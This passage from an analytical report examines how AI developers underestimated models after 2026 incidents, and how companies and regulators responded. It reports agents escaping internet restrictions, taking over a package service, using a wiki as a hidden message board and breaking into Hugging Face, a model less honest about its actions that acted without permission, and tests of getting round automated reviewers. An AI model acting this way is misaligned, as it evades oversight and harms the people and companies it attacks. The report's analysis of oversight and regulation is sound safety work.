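Hindsight distorts the likelihoods as well as the memory of the old forecast. Once people know that agents broke out through a package service, they tend to think it was bound to happen, so they assign the incident a higher chance at the lower level and update too little. A developer can ask staff or outsiders who don't know the outcome to estimate that chance from documents written beforehand. Details that were equally improbable at both levels cancel out, as long as both likelihoods describe the same event, so it doesn't matter that the exact sequence of events was extremely unlikely under any hypothesis.

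Forecasters can also easily double count the evidence from a vivid incident. A break-in, the press coverage of it and the company's admission are mostly one piece of evidence. If the developer in the first example treated the break-in and the admission as independent, and gave each a likelihood ratio of ten, its probability would rise from 10% to 92%, instead of the 53% it would reach by counting them once. Similarly, the 23 successful runs by the two Astra models on Zero Energy are not 23 independent pieces of evidence, because the models are closely related and every run shared the same setup error. A large danger can justify extra safeguards, but the estimate should still follow the evidence, because an inflated estimate will distort later decisions unrelated to the incident.

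Tests in which nothing happened are evidence too. Suppose a large round of testing has a 10% chance of leading to a break-in if the model is at the higher level and a 1% chance if it is at the lower one. A break-in is then ten times as likely at the higher level, so on its own it raises a prior of 10% to 53%, as before. But if the developer has run 30 such rounds with the same model and the other 29 were quiet, the probability falls to about 7%. This is because one break-in in 30 rounds is less likely at the higher level, where three would be expected, than at the lower one.

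That calculation assumes that no escapes in the quiet rounds went uncounted. If one of those rounds included an uncounted escape of the same kind, the true probability is 44%, not 7%, and if two did, it is 89%. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analysing the causes of one incident from searching for patterns across many, and describes both as at an early stage in AI safety. Searching for patterns requires records of near misses and of the total number of tests, so a developer has to decide what counts as a near miss before it starts testing. OpenAI's staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May and found the takeover of the package service on 5 July. If OpenAI had recorded both as near misses, it would have had reason to revise its forecast before the break-in.

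## What have developers changed in how they evaluate and decide?

A developer that has underestimated a model can improve its next estimate or change its rules so that a wrong estimate does less harm. Most of the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in the second half of 2026 limit the harm from wrong estimates. For instance, tighter confinement and closer monitoring of agents would help even if estimates did not improve. The companies changed their tests less, and OpenAI made its most important changes to its tests while it was rating Astra.

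### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model's abilities.

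ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests, was no longer much use because Astra scored 100% on it and might have come across its browser flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that the software's makers did not know about, although the test did not require this.

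In expert-led assessments, Astra then found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, a rating it had never given before. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities first and would not say when the general version would follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

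OpenAI improved how it made its estimate. It replaced a test that had become too easy for the model, ran the older model on the new one, and measured Astra with the access it planned to give approved defenders, not the more restricted public settings. The conclusion still depends on how OpenAI interprets its own threshold, which requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The evidence it published covers one browser, one operating system and the 20 recent flaws. Either OpenAI had more evidence than it published, or it interpreted "many" loosely and erred towards caution.

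When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, it did not name any outside organisation that had confirmed it. Irregular and AISI have since published hacking tests in which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither set out to apply OpenAI's threshold for Critical, so outsiders have still not confirmed the rating.

### Testing how a model behaves as well as what it can do

The evidence on the Hugging Face break-in points mainly to misjudged propensity, so a better test of hacking skill would have fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI's September evaluation of Astra also covered behaviour and included the test modelled on the break-in. Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in that test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did.

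Another test used ordinary office tasks, each starting just after an automated reviewer had blocked one of the model's actions. The model could stop, look for a safer way, try a similar command again, or exploit a badly configured setting to get round the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reported that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions before testing whether it did, and one test used a scenario based on an incident OpenAI already understood. A model can pass such a test and still misbehave in a situation the testers did not anticipate. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and METR and Redwood Research, which had examined the July agents, did not publish a check of Astra's results.

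Less than three weeks after the Critical rating, an agent based on a different model got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) ("OpenAI reveals a dangerous loss of control over a model").

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had called its most aligned to date. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

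Developers usually expect a new model to be at least as capable as the last one, and they can guess the improvement by extending a trend. They can't do the same with behaviour, which got worse within a month in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers therefore have to measure propensity again for every model, including one built from a well-behaved predecessor.

The cancellation also differed from the Astra rating in that OpenAI did not attribute it to a capability threshold. Altman described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. He may be right that the model would have been bad for users, but OpenAI cancelled the release at its own discretion and could decide differently next time. It has not published the score at which it would have to cancel. OpenAI plans to train the same base model further, so the decision delayed the use of that model's abilities but did not rule it out.

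### Who has to prove what

In August OpenAI treated uncertainty about Astra as reason enough for stricter controls. It has since written the same reasoning into more routine decisions.

If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In late June, before this rule applied, on-call staff let a suspicious hacking test continue. Under the rule, their uncertainty would have been a reason to stop it, provided the monitoring had graded the alert as serious enough.

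OpenAI applied similar reasoning to training. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather more evidence of good behaviour. It restarted the large run ten days later, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. It also wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, while OpenAI said only that the framework would evolve.

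The most developed version appeared on 28 September in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A *safety case*, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

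Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). The documentation must cover the training that shapes the model's behaviour, the confinement of its agents and the monitoring. Another member of staff then writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the safety argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the result. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must begin pausing every run that relied on that argument.

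| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Guidelines of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a review happens | Mainly before release, or when a model may have reached a threshold | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues |
| What the company has to show | That safeguards are sufficient for a model at High or Critical | That the run is safe enough, whatever level the model has reached |
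| Who can say no | OpenAI's leadership, which accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |
| What reopens the decision | New evidence about the model's ability or the safeguards | Any finding that could invalidate the argument, including an ignored alert |

The procedure makes OpenAI less dependent on its capability ratings. If OpenAI rates a Critical model as High, the run still needs a safety case, which limits the harm of the wrong rating but does not correct it. The dissenting report comes closest to correcting it, because someone outside the training team has to make a separate estimate. However, that person works for the same company and may know only what colleagues choose to share.

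A safety case that relied on the security of OpenAI's package service would have failed in early July, when the company learned that agents had taken over the service. But the new guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or customers, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The July agents were taking a test, so whether the guidelines would have stopped them depends on whether OpenAI treats such tests as part of training. OpenAI's August monitoring rule does cover evaluations.

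The guidelines also say that developers should track evaluation awareness, meaning how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training has to stop. This could improve developers' estimates, since a good result is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. They also say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that learns to please a grader with its reasoning may stop revealing what it is doing.

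OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because AI models become more complex in unforeseen ways as their abilities grow. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model that led the July break-in. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models it had released and "in some cases" to those it used internally, where they might evade human oversight. A developer that does its most thorough testing before a release will therefore learn least about the models it uses only internally.

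In November, OpenAI divided its precautions into stages for research, internal use and public release, and placed alignment testing at the point where staff start using a model. The new monitoring rule instead applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever OpenAI plans to do with the model. Safety cases apply even earlier, while training is still under way.

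The new rule still depends on someone estimating whether a half-trained model is as capable as Sol. If OpenAI underrates the model, the rule won't apply to it. Applying the rule to every model in the same training run, whatever its score, would avoid that problem but require more monitoring.

### Who makes the estimate now

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI closed its preparedness team at the end of July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The team was responsible for assessing whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways of containing those risks. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web later added in an editor's note that nobody disputes this division of the work and that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

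If the date is right, OpenAI broke up the team within about ten days of disclosing its part in the break-in, and about a week before announcing that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI evidently still reached a cautious conclusion about Astra under the new arrangement.

A specialist in charge of cybersecurity may know more about hacking than a general team. But staff inside a product or research team may find it harder to contradict their colleagues, and some risks don't belong clearly to one subject. The July incident began as a test of hacking skill but became dangerous because agents communicated and pursued goals that nobody had set. A cybersecurity specialist might reasonably have considered that someone else's responsibility.

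The formal chain of approval in OpenAI's framework, from the Safety Advisory Group to the leadership, did not change when the team changed. The September guidelines add individual vetoes for training runs and make the senior person responsible for a run accountable for its safety case, with consequences in performance reviews. A veto is useful only if its holder receives an accurate estimate, and in early July the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the agents' message board.

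Developers apply their own safety rules and also decide what those rules mean. In February, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not implemented required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported after the July break-in. On that reading, the need for safeguards also depended on OpenAI's own estimate of the model's autonomy. The new guidelines avoid this dispute for training runs because they apply whatever rating the model has.

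### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come from Mowshowitz's longer account, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

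| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope; a broader study of monitoring is only provisionally agreed |
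| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |

This is the change most likely to correct an estimate, but it would only correct estimates of how a model behaves. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, and Transluce can assess whether those tests are good. None of the four is assigned to check how well a model can hack, or whether OpenAI placed it at the right threshold. The follow-up with Transluce would come closer to this, since OpenAI intends to share how test results affect its release decisions.

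OpenAI's critics say it gives evaluators far less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluating organisations had very narrow scopes, that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Her remarks appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR story. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

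In July, scattered staff had the most accurate information about the agents, and some of them reportedly expected trouble. Because the messages are missing, an evaluator who sees only test records and model checkpoints may never learn that an employee's estimate was higher than the company's official one.

The publication rules are more balanced than the access arrangements. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, which would tell readers that something is missing but not what it is.

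Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the break-in. All three said the November terms walked back Altman's promise. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

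### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic must now reconsider certain earlier decisions in its regular Risk Reports. This matters for underestimates because the company has to do so even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas OpenAI, under its safety cases, reopens a decision only after someone finds a problem. However, Anthropic writes the reports itself, and although its policy provides for outside review, it doesn't show that reviewers will have the evidence to overturn a judgement.

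In its November study of Anthropic, METR included unreleased models and so arrived at a higher estimate of the acceleration than Anthropic had published. This is a rare public case of an outsider raising a developer's own figure. But readers can't check METR's reasoning in full because Anthropic removed some of the evidence.

In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this delayed the start of training by at least six weeks. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and it now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training.

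That last step adds a new trigger for evaluation. The triggers in Anthropic's 2023 policy were growth in computing power and the passage of time, so a new training method would count toward them only once someone had measured its effect on a model. Assessing the method's safety and monitorability beforehand gives an earlier warning that the next model may be harder to supervise, but it does not predict the model's abilities. Unless Anthropic also estimates how much the method will improve hacking or research skills, its forecast of those abilities could be as far off as it was before Mythos Preview.

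Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He therefore presented it as a precaution and did not say that any earlier estimate had been wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have checked whether the new standards would have caught the 2026 errors.

### A common measure of ability

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning in September to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. For such a body to decide when a company needs stronger safeguards, the companies would have to measure their models' abilities in the same way. On 30 November, Brockman and Altman proposed a starting point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed limit of ability, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει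 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") explains.

The proposed measure is *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

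Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity avoids several of the problems that make test scores too low. Testers read the model's probabilities directly, so refusals, the scaffold and the number of attempts allowed don't affect the result. Perplexity also changes gradually during training, which would give a developer more warning than a hacking test whose scores can jump from one model to the next.

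But perplexity misses much of what has surprised developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, and that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. A limit on a base model's perplexity would also miss the cheap post-training improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. For example, OpenAI plans to reuse the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, and every version trained from it would start with the same perplexity but could end with very different abilities.

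OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time to encourage the use of a common measure. The figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

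## What do laws and codes require after an estimate proves wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their 2026 changes voluntarily and can reverse them. The law can require a developer to forecast what its next models will be able to do, re-evaluate a model when the evidence changes, and report incidents. The European Union's rules cover all three. American state laws deal mainly with published safety policies, audits and incident reports. California is suing OpenAI under older laws that are not specific to AI.

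### Forecasting under the European Code

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The experts who chaired the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

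*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns those duties into ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

Each signatory writes a Framework that divides each major risk into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

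A dated estimate of this kind would have shown which of OpenAI's judgements Brockman was correcting in August. But outsiders might never see it, because the signatory gives the full Framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of approving it, and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code does not require companies to compare old forecasts with results. Its closest requirement is that safety margins allow for "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose results had typically been 1.7 times its forecasts, as in the earlier example, would have to take that into account, but the Code does not set a minimum margin.

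Its rules on elicitation are more demanding. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods, including extra computing power, better tools and further training, and must at least match what a malicious user could get out of the model. They also need enough staff to find bugs or refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Anthropic's 200,000-token bug was such a bug. The July agents are a harder case because they were neither malicious users nor a planned product. But Samwald and colleagues require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and list a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a source of risk.

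### Testing again

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the explanation has been "materially undermined". One such ground is a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Another is a sign that the original assessment was "materially inaccurate", which closely describes an underestimate.

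An update requires a full new risk assessment, but the company only has to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". If the company deliberately changes a released model, however, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models on the market, it must usually complete an update every six months. It must also hand over any update within five business days of approving it, although approval itself has no deadline.

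The company must reassess its whole Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that the risks are unacceptable. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package service, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, arguably fits that definition.

### Reporting incidents

The deadlines for incidents are much more precise. They run from the day the developer learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

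| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI says it found its link to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so the five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, about a week before the Commission could enforce the rules.

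A developer has to report a near miss to the AI Office only as part of a pattern connected with a serious incident. So on 5 July, OpenAI might have had to do its own reassessment but would not have had to send the AI Office a report.

### Models that a company never releases

OpenAI did not plan to release the model behind most of the break-in, so it matters whether the rules cover internal models. In principle, the Code covers them. A company's Framework must take account of the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, and "use" includes the company's own internal use. A signatory may continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The incident deadlines make no exception for unreleased models.

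But a Model Report is due only before release, and the six-month updates apply only to models on the market, so an internal model may never have a report to correct. A released model involved in the same incident does have a report. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol should have one, and some of the July agents ran on it. The Code extends the duty to released models that are similar to the model involved in the incident, meaning that their abilities and tendencies are materially alike. This works badly for large underestimates, because if an incident shows that an internal model is far more capable than anything its developer has released, the released models are no longer clearly similar to it.

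The Code also can't extend the AI Act, and the Act's own reach is disputed. In August, Constantin reported that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the unreleased model. In October, Constantin (2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*) wrote that lawyers were contesting whether the Act applied to the incidents. The Act contains exemptions for research, but according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* ("The Commission targets OpenAI and Anthropic over cyberattacks"), regulators could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

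### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One group concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can do its own evaluation of a model.

In September the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about another case. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) ("European Union examines a serious security incident") reports that thousands of the company's agents had used a German wiki for software developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission's spokesman did not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

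OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about a further incident, known as RubyGems, but had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Code's deadlines don't resolve this, because they start only once an incident counts as serious.

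By October the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It did so because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Newsit reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and that fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies.

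### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. As enacted, the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law does not require them to forecast when a model will reach a threshold.

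Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident without injuries can count if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify.

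SB 53 covers internal models more clearly than the European rules do. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about such risks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A reasonable, honest underestimate is therefore lawful, but repeating it after learning it was wrong might not be.

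SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so disputes can depend on what the framework means. In a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated the law and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As announced when the governor signed it in December 2025, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits. Unlike incident reporting, an audit can find a low estimate that has caused no harm, but the next audit may be many months away.

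Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, making commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor might question an estimate that a company's own staff had accepted. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not change the deadlines in the state laws.

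### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous", not that it misjudged them. He says it did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. This is almost the opposite of Brockman's explanation. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence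 that capable agents "are now able to work around technical controls". OpenAI presents this as a discovery, but the state says the company already knew it. The evidence of earlier alerts helps the state on this point, though OpenAI could have known that agents had reached the internet without expecting them to break into another company.

The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the figure is OpenAI's own count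 of lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but an order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

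OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Infobae reports that Altman later called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

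### One case under all the rules

Suppose a developer has signed the Code and is subject to the state laws. On 1 March 2027 it learns that agents running on an unreleased model have broken into another company's network and copied data. Nobody is hurt. On 15 March new tests show that the model belongs one risk tier higher than the developer had reported.

| Rule | What the developer owes | By when |
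|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A report, if the break-in counts as an incident | 4 March |
| EU Code | An initial report to the AI Office | 6 March |
| California's SB 53 | A report, if the break-in counts as a critical safety incident | 16 March |
| EU Code | A follow-up report, if the incident is unresolved | 3 April, if the first report went in on 6 March |
| EU Code | A reassessed Framework, with a new estimate for the next tier | No fixed date; the AI Office gets it within five business days of approval |
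| California's SB 53 | The changed framework, with reasons | 30 days after the change |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of new assessments of risk from internal use | The next quarterly summary |
| EU Code | A final report with a root-cause analysis | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The break-in triggers all the fixed deadlines, and none of these rules sets one for reporting that an estimate was too low. If the developer had learned the same thing on 15 March from a better test instead of a break-in, it would owe no incident report in Europe or California. It would still have to revise its Framework, but it could take a "reasonable" time over any released model's report and would have no deadline for correcting what it had said about the internal one.

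The Code does not specify whether a released model still counts as "similar" to one that has turned out to be a tier higher, so the developer would have to decide. Incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. The Code does not require the developer to tell the company its agents broke into, so any duty to do so would have to come from other laws.

The Code's rule on continued use gives no date either, but it would apply immediately. From 15 March, the developer could keep using the model internally only if it judged the risks of the higher tier acceptable, with a safety margin that accounted for its recent error.
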